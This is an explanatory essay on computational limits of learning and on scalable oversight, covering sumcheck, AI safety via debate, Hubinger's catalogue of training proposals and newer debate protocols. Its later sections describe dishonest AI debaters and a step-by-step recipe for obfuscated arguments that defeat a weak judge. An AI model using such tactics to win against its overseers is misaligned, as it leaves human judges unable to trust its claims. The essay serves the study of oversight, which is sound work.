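In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but only she has the key for decrypting them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a labelled example of decryption. Alice can decrypt quickly, so a fairly small circuit can do it too, and by the Occam bound Eve needs only a moderate number of examples. If an efficient learner could learn to decrypt from them, Eve could read Alice's messages.

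With public-key encryption, Eve has all the information she needs but no feasible way to use it. If Alice and her correspondent had instead met in advance and agreed on a long list of random bits to scramble their messages, there would be no small circuit to find, and Eve couldn't learn anything even with unlimited computation.

Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules with this property. They showed that an efficient algorithm for learning Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states) or constant-depth threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network) could be used to break the widely used RSA cryptosystem. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing. It also holds for any form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, so letting the learner choose from a larger class of such hypotheses doesn't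 help.

This argument depends on the cryptography being secure. Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI in December that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but they said that the newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. If RSA turned out to be easy to break, Kearns and Valiant's theorem would remain true but would no longer be evidence that learning is hard. However, other assumptions also imply that threshold circuits are hard to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including the hardness of a lattice problem and of a problem about random logical formulas.

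These results concern the worst case, which is a more important limitation. Pitt and Valiant stress that their proofs show learning to be infeasible only for particular distributions of examples, and that natural distributions may be easier. The theorems are therefore compatible with the success of neural networks on photographs and ordinary text, which are not encrypted messages.

### Parity with and without noise

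A *parity function* picks out some of the n bits in its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. There are 2^n such functions, but a learner can find the right one without trying them all. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, explain the usual shortcut. If one example is the sum of several others, counting 1 + 1 as 0, its label is the sum of their labels. A learner can therefore treat the examples as linear equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination. With 1,000 bits, this takes about a billion steps, or one second.

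Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability η. If the learner adds up s labels, the result is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^s.$$

When η = 1/4, the sum of ten labels is correct 50.05% of the time. With 1,000 bits, elimination typically adds up about 500 labels, so the probability that its answer is correct exceeds 1/2 by only 2^(−501).

If the inputs are uniformly random, about 22,000 examples are still enough to identify the true parity function, because with a probability of about 99% it will have the fewest mismatches. The learner can find it by counting the mismatches for all 2^1000, or about 10^301, parity functions. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) gives the general scaling of this brute-force method. For n-bit inputs, the number of examples is proportional to n, while the time grows like n·2^n.

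Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which adds up far fewer labels. With 1,000 bits, the learner can divide each example into five blocks of 200 bits. It groups examples that agree in the last block and adds one member of each group to all the others, so that their last block becomes zero. After it does the same for three more blocks, only the first block can contain 1s, and each remaining vector is the sum of 16 examples. The learner looks for a vector that is a 1 followed by zeros, because the sum of the 16 labels is then a noisy reading of the first bit of the secret. This reading is correct with probability of about 1/2 + 2^(−17), so the learner repeats the process billions of times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote and moves on to the next bit.

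In general, the method needs 2^(O(n/log n)) time and 2^(O(n/log n)) examples, because the groups work only if enough examples agree in a whole block. For 1,000 bits, a single pass takes about 8 × 10^60 examples, which is far below 10^301 but still infeasible. Vadim Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of examples to slightly more than n by creating artificial ones from sums of real ones, but this increases the time to 2^(O(n/log log n)).

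*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that no one has improved on either method in over 20 years. That is some evidence that noisy parity is hard, although the Exponential Time Hypothesis also stood for more than two decades before AI models refuted it.

Lower bounds for whole families of algorithms look like stronger evidence. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites an exponential lower bound for learners that use only statistical averages of the data, a family that includes many standard learning algorithms. But the method of Blum and colleagues is faster than this bound would allow. The bound doesn't apply to it because it uses combinations of individual examples. Kothari and colleagues developed an algorithm for the related problem of proving that no parity function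 fits much more than half of the labels, and showed that it is faster than a powerful general technique called sum-of-squares could be. A lower bound for a large family of algorithms can therefore be misleading about what is possible outside that family.

### A universal learner

The results so far assume that the learner is given the class containing the true rule. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) drops this assumption by applying Levin's universal search to learning algorithms. The search now checks candidates by testing them on held-out examples.

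Given n examples and a time limit T(n), the universal learner takes the first log n programs in a list of all programs. It runs each one on 99% of the examples for at most T(n) steps, and each program that finishes outputs a predictor. It then tests the predictors on the remaining 1% and outputs the best one. On average, its error is at most

$$\min_{i \le \log n} \text{error}\big(M_i \text{ on } 0.99n \text{ examples}\big) + 10\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n + \log 2}{n}},$$

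where M_i is program number i. The last term covers the risk that a poor predictor does well in the final test by luck.

Nakkiran derives the following theorem from this. Suppose that some learning algorithm within the time limit has an error of at most C·n^(−α) on a certain distribution, for large enough n and some α below 1/2. Then for large enough n the universal learner's error on that distribution is at most 1.01·C·n^(−α), plus terms that shrink faster. The universal learner runs only slightly longer than T(n), and nobody has to know which algorithm achieves the first bound. Nakkiran concludes that algorithm design is a solved problem as far as asymptotic rates are concerned.

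The problem is again how large n has to be. The universal learner tries only the first log n programs, so it needs at least exp(k) examples to reach program k. A trillion examples are enough for 27 programs. A ten-bit program comes after about a thousand shorter ones, so the learner doesn't try it until it has about 10^444 examples. Nakkiran mentions that the list also contains the exact weights of the language model GPT-3. At 16 bits for each of its 175 billion weights, that program's position on the list is a number with more than 800 billion digits, and the required number of examples is e to the power of that number.

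Testing needs far less data than this. About 373,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the errors of 2^100 predictors to within one percentage point each, with 99% confidence. But to get 2^100 predictors, the learner would have to run 2^100 programs. Nakkiran's learner tries only log n of them, which keeps its running time close to T(n) but means it needs an impractically large number of examples. Levin's search instead takes an impractically long time to run.

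Nakkiran's theorem seems to contradict the "no free lunch" theorems, which show in various ways that no learner is best for everything. The resolution lies mainly in the order of the quantifiers:

$$\text{No free lunch:} \quad \forall A \;\; \forall n \;\; \exists D: \; A \text{ does badly on } D \text{ with } n \text{ examples}.$$

$$\text{Nakkiran:} \quad \exists A \;\; \forall D, M \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall n \ge N: \; A \text{ does about as well as } M \text{ on } D.$$

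In the no-free-lunch theorems, the bad distribution can depend on n. For a learner with n examples, it could consist of 100n objects, each labeled by a coin toss. The learner can only guess the labels of objects it hasn't seen. A program with all the labels built in would get everything right, but it would typically need about 100n bits, so the universal learner wouldn't try it for a very long time. Nakkiran's theorem keeps the distribution fixed while n grows, so the learner eventually sees nearly all of the objects.

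The theorem also compares the universal learner only with algorithms that a computer can run, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems allow comparison with any function. Each of these algorithms has a finite description and is therefore on the list.

### Learning from the steps

Suppose each example for the 1,000-gate circuit also includes the output of every gate. The learner can then identify the gates one at a time. Each gate has 2^24, or about 17 million, possible descriptions, so there are about 17 billion to test in total instead of 2^24,000. If every gate matches its recorded outputs, the complete circuit matches all the examples, and the Occam bound of 1.7 million examples still applies.

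Joshi and colleagues study this effect in a model based on how language models write. A rule f looks at the text so far and produces the next token (a word or part of a word). After T repetitions, the last token is the answer, and the tokens before it form the *chain of thought*. The learner sees either complete chains or only questions and answers. In both cases, it is judged on whether it gets the final answer right.

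Since the same rule f produces every token, longer chains don't make the set F of possible rules any larger. Joshi and colleagues show that

$$m \le \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough, however long the chains are and even if the learner sees only the answers.

The two cases differ in how much computation learning takes. A complete chain of T tokens splits into T separate examples of which token follows a given text. The learner needs only one rule that fits all of them, so if fitting a rule to single steps is easy, learning the whole process is easy too. Without the chains, the learner has to find a rule whose hidden steps lead to the right answers.

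For instance, let f be a weighted vote of the last d bits. Linear programming can find suitable weights from complete chains in polynomial time. But if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from answers alone, because repeated votes of this kind can simulate such circuits.

A broader example covers all programs up to a given size. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a table that specifies what to do for each internal state and symbol read. With 100 states and three symbols, the table has 300 entries, and there are 600^300, or about 10^833, possible tables. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound gives about 385,000 examples, regardless of how long the machine runs. Brute force would have to try all 10^833 tables if it had only the answers. But in a complete chain, each token records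 what the machine wrote, how it moved and which state it entered, so the learner can reconstruct the situation before each step and copy the corresponding entry into its table. If an entry never comes up in the data, the learner can fill in anything.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later refined the bounds on the number of examples needed. It covers possibly infinite classes, replacing ln|F| with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples doesn't depend on T when the learner sees complete chains. With answers only, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the class.

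Their bound for complete chains contains a factor that may be exponential in the VC dimension, though it is modest for many natural classes. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) aims to use the fewest possible examples with simple and efficient algorithms, under a stricter standard that counts a single wrong token as failure.

Real language models also generate their tokens partly at random. For this case, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that learning to accuracy ε from complete chains of M steps takes no more examples than learning a single step to accuracy ε/M. With a thousand steps and ε = 0.01, the single step has to be accurate to 0.00001, so long chains can still require many examples.

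All of these results require someone to supply the steps. Hanneke and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to studying mathematics with a master who shows either just polished proofs or also the false starts and abandoned approaches behind them. In Joshi and colleagues' model, the chains come from an expert who follows a rule in the learner's class and shows every step, so a textbook solution that leaves out half of the reasoning doesn't qualify.

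The expert must therefore already have a feasible method. Alice could write out how she decrypts a message, but Eve could then read the rest. People can similarly write out solutions to problems they know how to solve. If nobody has a method, the learner has only the answers to learn from, much like an AI debater trained on verdicts alone, and the hardness results apply again.

Learning may also be feasible with a few complete chains and many plain answers. Joshi and colleagues ask how few chains would be enough if answers were unlimited, and leave the question open.

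## Weak judges and provers with unlimited computation

In the examples so far, the verifier checks one finished object, such as a list of 300 friends, a program's output or a rule that fits the data. That doesn't work for a claim like "this formula has exactly three million solutions", because a list of three million solutions wouldn't show that there are no others. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier can also ask the prover randomly chosen questions. This lets a weak verifier check far harder claims, and several proposals for overseeing AI systems build on the idea. However, even an honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computation to answer.

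Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, give an example of how a verifier can test a prover's claim by asking questions. Suppose a prover claims that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles the names and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks differ, a prover with unlimited computation can always tell. If they are the same, it has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

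### Sumcheck

The most important protocol of this kind is *sumcheck*, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a sum with exponentially many terms. One use is counting the solutions of a logical formula. For example, the formula "(x or y) and z" is true for three of the eight settings of its variables.

Both parties start by turning the formula into a polynomial. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "a and b" with ab, and replace "a or b" with a + b − ab. This gives

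$$g(x,y,z) = (x + y - xy)\,z.$$

When every variable is 0 or 1, g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the number of solutions is the sum of g over the eight settings. The protocol also relies on g's values at inputs such as x = 5, which have no meaning in the original formula. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters.

In the first round, the prover leaves x open and adds up everything else:

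$$g_1(x) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} g(x,y,z) = x + 1.$$

The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed total of 3. It then picks a random number for x, say 5, and calculates g₁(5) = 6. The prover must then show that the remaining sum, with x fixed at 5, is 6. The next two rounds handle y and z in the same way, with the verifier picking, say, 3 and 2. No sum remains after that, so the verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) itself and checks that it matches the value from the last round.

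| | Honest prover, claims 3 | Lying prover, claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: polynomial sent | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Value at random x = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Round 2: polynomial sent | 5 − 4y | 5 + y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Value at random y = 3 | −7 | 8 |
| Round 3: polynomial sent | −7z | 8z |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 − 7 = −7 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
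| Value at random z = 2 | −14 | 16 |
| Verifier's own g(5, 3, 2) | −14, accepts | −14, rejects |

To pass the first check, the lying prover has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it can't send the true one. Both polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. Unless the verifier picks the meeting point, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. It can pass every check except the last, where the verifier knows the true value. The chance that the verifier picks the meeting point is at most 1/101 per round, so the prover's chance of getting away with the lie is at most about 3% overall.

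The verifier has to pick its random numbers from a large range. The lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 meet at x = 0, so if the verifier could pick only 0 or 1, this lie would go undetected half the time in the first round alone.

If a variable appears several times in the formula, the polynomials have a higher degree, so two different ones can agree at more points. *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the general bound. With m variables, a degree of at most d in each and a prime p, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most md/p. For 100 variables, degree 10 and a 128-bit prime, the bound is about 3 × 10^(−36).

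### The honest prover's work

With 100 variables, the prover's first polynomial is a sum over the other 99. If it is linear, the prover needs its value at two points, and each value is a sum of 2^99 terms. The first message therefore takes 2^100 terms, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take 40 trillion years to compute at a billion terms a second. Each later message needs half as many terms as the one before, so the later messages together roughly double the total. The verifier reads 100 short messages and evaluates g once, which takes a fraction of a second. For some formulas the prover can find a shortcut, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

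Theorists were slow to recognise how much interactive proofs can do. As Chang and colleagues recount, they believed for a while that such proofs couldn't even cover every claim that a formula has no solution. Then Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and two colleagues proved otherwise, and Adi Shamir extended their result to all of PSPACE. If IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier, the theorem is

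$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}.$$

The proof that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE is fairly easy. As with Hex, a computer can go through every possible conversation and reuse its memory. To prove that every PSPACE problem is also in IP, Shamir used the fact that any such problem can be written as a formula with alternating "there is" and "for all" conditions. The protocol turns these conditions into arithmetic too, with extra steps to keep the polynomials' degrees low.

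Shamir's protocol can require as much work from the prover for easy claims as for hard ones. According to MIT, if a computation uses S bits of memory, the prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove its result, however quickly the computation itself finished. With 1,000 bits of memory and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10^3000 steps. Later protocols avoid this for many problems. They are called *doubly efficient* because the honest prover runs in feasible time and the verifier in far less.

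### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the idea of a weak judge to training AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems receive a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie.

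For example, the question might be where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters always choose the best available reply, that path shows which side the whole tree supports.

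For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and give the debaters unlimited computation. If H has to answer alone, it can solve problems in P. With one debater who supplies evidence, it can solve problems in NP. With a polynomial number of alternating statements, it can solve everything in PSPACE. The proof takes a few lines. A standard result says that for every PSPACE problem there is a suitable H such that

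$$q \text{ is true} \iff \exists x_0 \; \forall x_1 \; \exists x_2 \cdots : \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. If q is true, Alice has a first statement from which she can win whatever Bob replies. If q is false, Bob has a winning reply to any first statement she makes. Under optimal play, Alice therefore wins exactly when q is true.

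To play optimally, a debater has to know which statements lead to a win. If each statement is one bit and the debate has 100 statements, there are 2^100 possible debates. A debater without a shortcut has to search through them before making the first move, which is about as much work as the honest prover does in sumcheck.

In the paper's example of counting primes, Alice states how many primes there are below 2^n and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can easily test. But Alice has to know the exact count. There are about 10^58 primes below 2^200, and if she is off by one, Bob can trace the error to a single number and win. The best method that Irving and colleagues mention takes about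 2^(n/2) steps, which for n = 200 is again 2^100. A truthful Alice who can't do the calculation has no winning strategy.

The same paper includes one experiment with AI debaters, in a much smaller game. Both debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them has to lie about which digit it is. They take turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a neural network. Before each move, a debater simulates 10,000 continuations. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with debate. Since the picture has 784 pixels, the game has at most about 2 × 10^17 possible sequences of moves, compared with 10^30 for the 100-bit debate. The result is encouraging for games in which strong play is computationally feasible, but it provides little evidence about debates in which it isn't.

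Irving and colleagues write that no practical system can play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they admit that this is "far from a solid argument". In a debate about the likely outcome of a random process, a liar could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Specifying all the random numbers in the question makes the theorem apply again, but they expect it to be useless in practice because they doubt that any realistic agent could learn to play the resulting game.

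### When the judge is a black box

Sumcheck and debate both let a weak judge verify answers to any problem in PSPACE. Sumcheck needs only one prover, but when the judge is a person, the second debater, Bob, is essential.

In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier calculated g(5, 3, 2). Now suppose g is a person's judgment instead of a formula, so that each of the eight settings of x, y and z stands for a yes/no question. There is no question for (5, 3, 2). The verifier can construct a suitable polynomial from the person's eight answers, but generally needs all eight to find its value at a random point. With 100 variables, the verifier would have to ask 2^100 questions, which the protocol was supposed to avoid.

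IP = PSPACE doesn't *relativise*. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle. Chang and colleagues proved that with a randomly chosen oracle, IP and PSPACE are different with probability 1. Their example problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes on an odd number of n-bit strings. A computer with little memory can do this by querying every string and tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even. But changing the oracle's answer on a single string changes the correct result, and a polynomial-time verifier is very unlikely to query that string. For n = 100 and a million queries, the chance that it queries a given string, averaged over all strings, is about 8 × 10^(−25). The verifier therefore can't reliably distinguish the two cases, whatever the prover sends.

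They also proved that a single prover can't always convince the verifier that a search of the oracle would find nothing. This matters for oversight because the claim being checked is often that an answer has no serious flaw.

With a black-box judge, the single-prover guarantee is false even though the prover has unlimited computation. Adding a second prover with opposite interests restores the guarantee. Alice and Bob can argue about whether the count is odd or even as they did about primes. In each round, Alice says how many strings in each half get a yes, and Bob names a half where she is wrong. After 100 rounds, the judge queries one string. The general proof works the same way, because H only has to evaluate the statements the debaters actually made. Nobody needs to know how H reaches its verdict, so debate solves all PSPACE problems relative to any oracle.

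Alice, the honest debater, still has to query 2^100 strings to know the right count. If the oracle stands for human judgment, she has to predict how a person would answer each of 2^100 questions.

Geoffrey Irving later concluded from such results that theorems about interactive proofs are relevant to AI safety only if they relativise. His reason is that researchers can ask people questions but can't write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it at x = 5. They could train a neural network to predict the person's verdicts and apply sumcheck to the network, but the proof would then be about the network's verdicts, including its mistakes.

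Irving calls the rule a heuristic, partly because he doesn't define precisely what counts as a non-relativising result. The rule also applies only when the judge is something like a human, and single-prover protocols may work well if a program can check the answers. A theorem that relativises isn't necessarily useful, since an oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines.

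### A catalogue of proposals

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same analysis to other proposals for training AI systems with human feedback. His catalogue asks which complexity class each proposal *accesses*. The human is a polynomial-time algorithm H that can query the model M during training. A proposal accesses a class C if

$$\forall L \in C \;\; \exists H \;\; \forall M \in \text{Opt}(H): \quad M \text{ solves } L,$$

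where Opt(H) is the set of models that score as well as possible in training when the human follows strategy H. In words, for every problem in the class there is a feasible way for the human to behave that makes every optimal model right about that problem. The definition limits H but says nothing about how long M may take. Hubinger explicitly allows the models to be arbitrarily strong.

In *amplification*, a human answers questions by having the model answer sub-questions, and the model learns to imitate the resulting answers. In *recursive reward modelling*, the human uses AI assistants to evaluate a new model's behaviour, and the new model learns to get good evaluations. In *market making*, one model predicts what the human will eventually believe, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training reaches its optimum when no argument can change the prediction.

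| Proposal | Class accessed | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the human | P | solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | EXP | solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | exponentially long evidence, checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | solvable by any program that always stops |

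In debate with cross-examination, a debater can question copies of the opponent that don't remember each other's answers, which makes it harder for the opponent to keep changing its story. Pointers let the human refer to texts of any length while reading only small parts of them. These results are all lower bounds, so a proposal may be able to do more. Hubinger first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE, then moved them up to EXP in a follow-up.

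In his proof for amplification, the model does nearly all the computation. Suppose the question is what a certain program outputs after 2^100 steps. To describe the computer at step i, the human asks the model for a few details about step i − 1 and applies one rule of the program. This is easy for the human, because even the number 2^100 has only 101 binary digits. An optimal model always gives the same answer as the human would with its help. It is right about step 0, so it must be right about step 1, and so on up to step 2^100. But unless there is a shortcut, the model has to carry out all 2^100 steps to get the answer. The result for recursive reward modelling follows, because the human can reward the new model for giving the answers that amplification would produce.

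Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so optimal debaters could conceivably run in polynomial time. But theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems in EXP take more than polynomial time, and for any time limit that a program can calculate, some problem in R takes longer. So the further down the table a proposal is, the less realistic its optimal model becomes.

### The dispute about what the classes mean

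In the discussion of the catalogue, one critic argued that these results undermine the case for the proposals. The optimal models solve problems outside P (for debate, this assumes that P differs from PSPACE), and in practice nobody can build a machine that does that. The existing safety arguments are about optimal models, so they don't establish that the models developers actually train would be safe. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones. He didn't think this counted against the proposals themselves, but thought they would need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

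A defender replied that the complexity classes are only analogies, as Irving and colleagues had said about their own theorem. In the analogy, P stands for whatever the human can work out alone. The critic would then be assuming that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. The defender also thought the literal reading doesn't fit people. A person can solve any SAT formula with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is as hard as any problem in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

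On this view, the theorems are like proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best policy with unlimited data and computation. Engineers never have those resources, but they may still place more trust in a method that began with such a proof. The defender found the proof for debate the most convincing. It narrows a disagreement down to a point that the judge can settle, which is how debate is supposed to work in practice. The proofs for amplification and market making have the human simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects to happen.

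The critic is right that the theorems guarantee nothing about any model with a realistic amount of computation. But an optimum that no model can reach can still be informative, as the defenders say, because it tests the rules of debate. If lies could win under optimal play, the rules would be at fault, and better debaters wouldn't help. The 2018 theorem shows that this can't happen when the judge never makes mistakes. A proposal that failed this test would need new rules before anyone worried about how much computation it needs.

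The ranking in the table is harder to defend. If M also has to run in polynomial time, it can solve only problems in P, so all the proposals end up in the same row. The ranking therefore gives no reason to expect amplification to work better than debate with real models, even though amplification reaches EXP and debate only PSPACE.

People can benefit from AI without models that solve problems outside P. One commenter gave the example of estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design. This problem is in P, but an AI system might invent a much better algorithm for it than any human has. The system can do that work in feasible time, but theorems about provers with unlimited computation don't show whether it can also defend the result to a human judge in feasible time against an opponent trying to discredit it.

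## Debate protocols an honest AI can afford

In the 2018 version of debate, an honest debater may have to search through 2^100 possible debates before making its first statement. Newer protocols reduce this to an amount of work an AI system could conceivably do. In exchange, they limit which true claims an honest debater can defend.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that a person could check given enough time. Suppose that reviewing a long contract consists of answering 100,000 small questions, such as whether one clause contradicts another. At a minute per question, a lawyer would need about 42 working weeks. With the paper's protocol, two AI systems do the whole review and the lawyer answers one question.

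Alice claims that the contract is sound and writes out the complete review, including the answer she expects the lawyer to give to every question. Bob then names one entry he considers wrong, and the lawyer looks only at that entry. If Alice is honest, every entry is right and Bob has no error to name. If she is lying, at least one entry is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the review himself.

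If the review takes T steps and each question has l symbols, the costs are

$$\text{honest debater: } O(T \log T), \qquad \text{judge: } O(l \log T), \qquad \text{human judgments: } O(1).$$

The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation, and it treats the lawyer as a black box. For a review of a million steps, with the hidden constant set to 1, the honest debater needs about 20 million operations. This is feasible because the debaters argue about one fixed computation, and the honest debater can find the correct answer by running it.

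If a computation of T steps uses only S bits of memory, Alice can state what the memory contained halfway through instead of handing over the full record. Bob has run the same computation, so he compares her statement with his own result and names the half that contains the error. They repeat this within that half, and after 20 rounds a dispute about a million steps is narrowed to a single step. The judge's time is O(S log T).

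The theorem requires that a complete argument exist, that a person could check every step of it, and that it be short enough to write out. Counting the primes below 2^200 takes about 2^100 steps, so defending the count is still infeasible for an honest debater. The theorem also leaves out the work of finding a solution. If Alice drafts the contract as well, the bound covers the computation needed to defend her draft but not to produce it.

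Both debaters also have to predict the lawyer's answers accurately. If an honest Alice is wrong about 0.1% of them, her review contains about 100 entries that the lawyer would reject, and a dishonest Bob needs only one to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol would still work if the debaters' predictions were only roughly correct.

### When people give different answers

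Lawyers don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. For each question, Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. The result is random as long as at least one of them is honest. That number and Alice's probability determine whether the entry is a yes or a no, and the review continues.

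If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts that question to many people. In an example about research on caffeine and learning, Alice excludes a study because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the share of raters who find one is close enough to 75%, she wins.

Errors too small for anyone to notice could add up over 100,000 questions. The theorem therefore requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than Kε, for some fixed number K. The honest debater's work is then O(K²T log T), and the number of human judgments is O(K²). If a single bad clause makes the whole contract unsound, K can be as large as the number of questions. K² is then 10 billion, far more than the lawyer's 100,000 questions. The protocol saves human effort only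 if K is well below √T, which is about 316 here.

Even when K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to collect 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the disputed question. These constants can probably be improved a lot, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. But the protocol compares shares of raters to within 1/600, and measuring a share that precisely still takes on the order of 100,000 answers. The "constant number of human judgments" is therefore so far realistic only when people reliably agree.

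### Obfuscated arguments

The original hope was that debate would also work for arguments far too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes attempts at this in 2020, in which debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but failed at least one easy physics question.

The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. They used a structured format to make debaters commit to specific claims instead of dodging questions, and they added cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. Some debaters could have steered the discussion back to the same question forever, so the researchers deducted part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

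But the researchers found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which both sides know are flawed but neither can feasibly find the flaw in. For instance, a dishonest Alice can argue that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime but don't reveal its factors, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong but not which half of her argument to attack. If he could always choose the right half, about 1,000 choices would lead him to a factor.

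Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because it looks suspicious. They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle and asserts two things:

$$(1)\; A \qquad\qquad (2)\; A \Rightarrow F.$$

Because F is false, exactly one of her two assertions, A and A ⇒ F, is false, and finding out which one means settling whether A is true. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. Together these imply A, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. She can defend A ⇒ F in the same way.

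After 20 rounds, the tree has about a million claims at the bottom, and only one is false. Alice only has to invent the statements along the path that the debate follows. Bob has to know which branch contains the flaw at every fork. If he guesses instead, he will find the flaw in about one in a million debates.

A judge can't distrust every long argument in which Bob fails to find a mistake, because a dishonest Bob can claim that an honest argument has a flaw he can't locate. Whether or not the flaw exists, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps look fine whenever anyone checks them. The honest physics arguments had this problem too. Some had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a claim to side with the honest debater.

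One commenter suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. But an expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches to physics problems have gone badly before, which is hard to prove to a layperson step by step.

These experiments were informal, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is hard to say how common the problem would be in other fields. But the problem requires only statements that neither side can settle, and there are many of those.

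Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are conclusions for which a prover can write down an argument that a verifier can check in polynomial time using random numbers. The doubly efficient protocol works within the same limit. Its debaters can avoid going through an entire argument only if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

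### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) bases its protocol on robustness. Alice, the prover, again splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. After the last split, a person judges a single question. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

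Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible values of its smallest factor into 100 ranges. As far as either of them can tell, each range is equally likely to contain the factor, so Bob gives each a 1% chance. These estimates add up to 100%, which implies that a factor exists, so Bob rejects Alice's main claim without knowing the factor.

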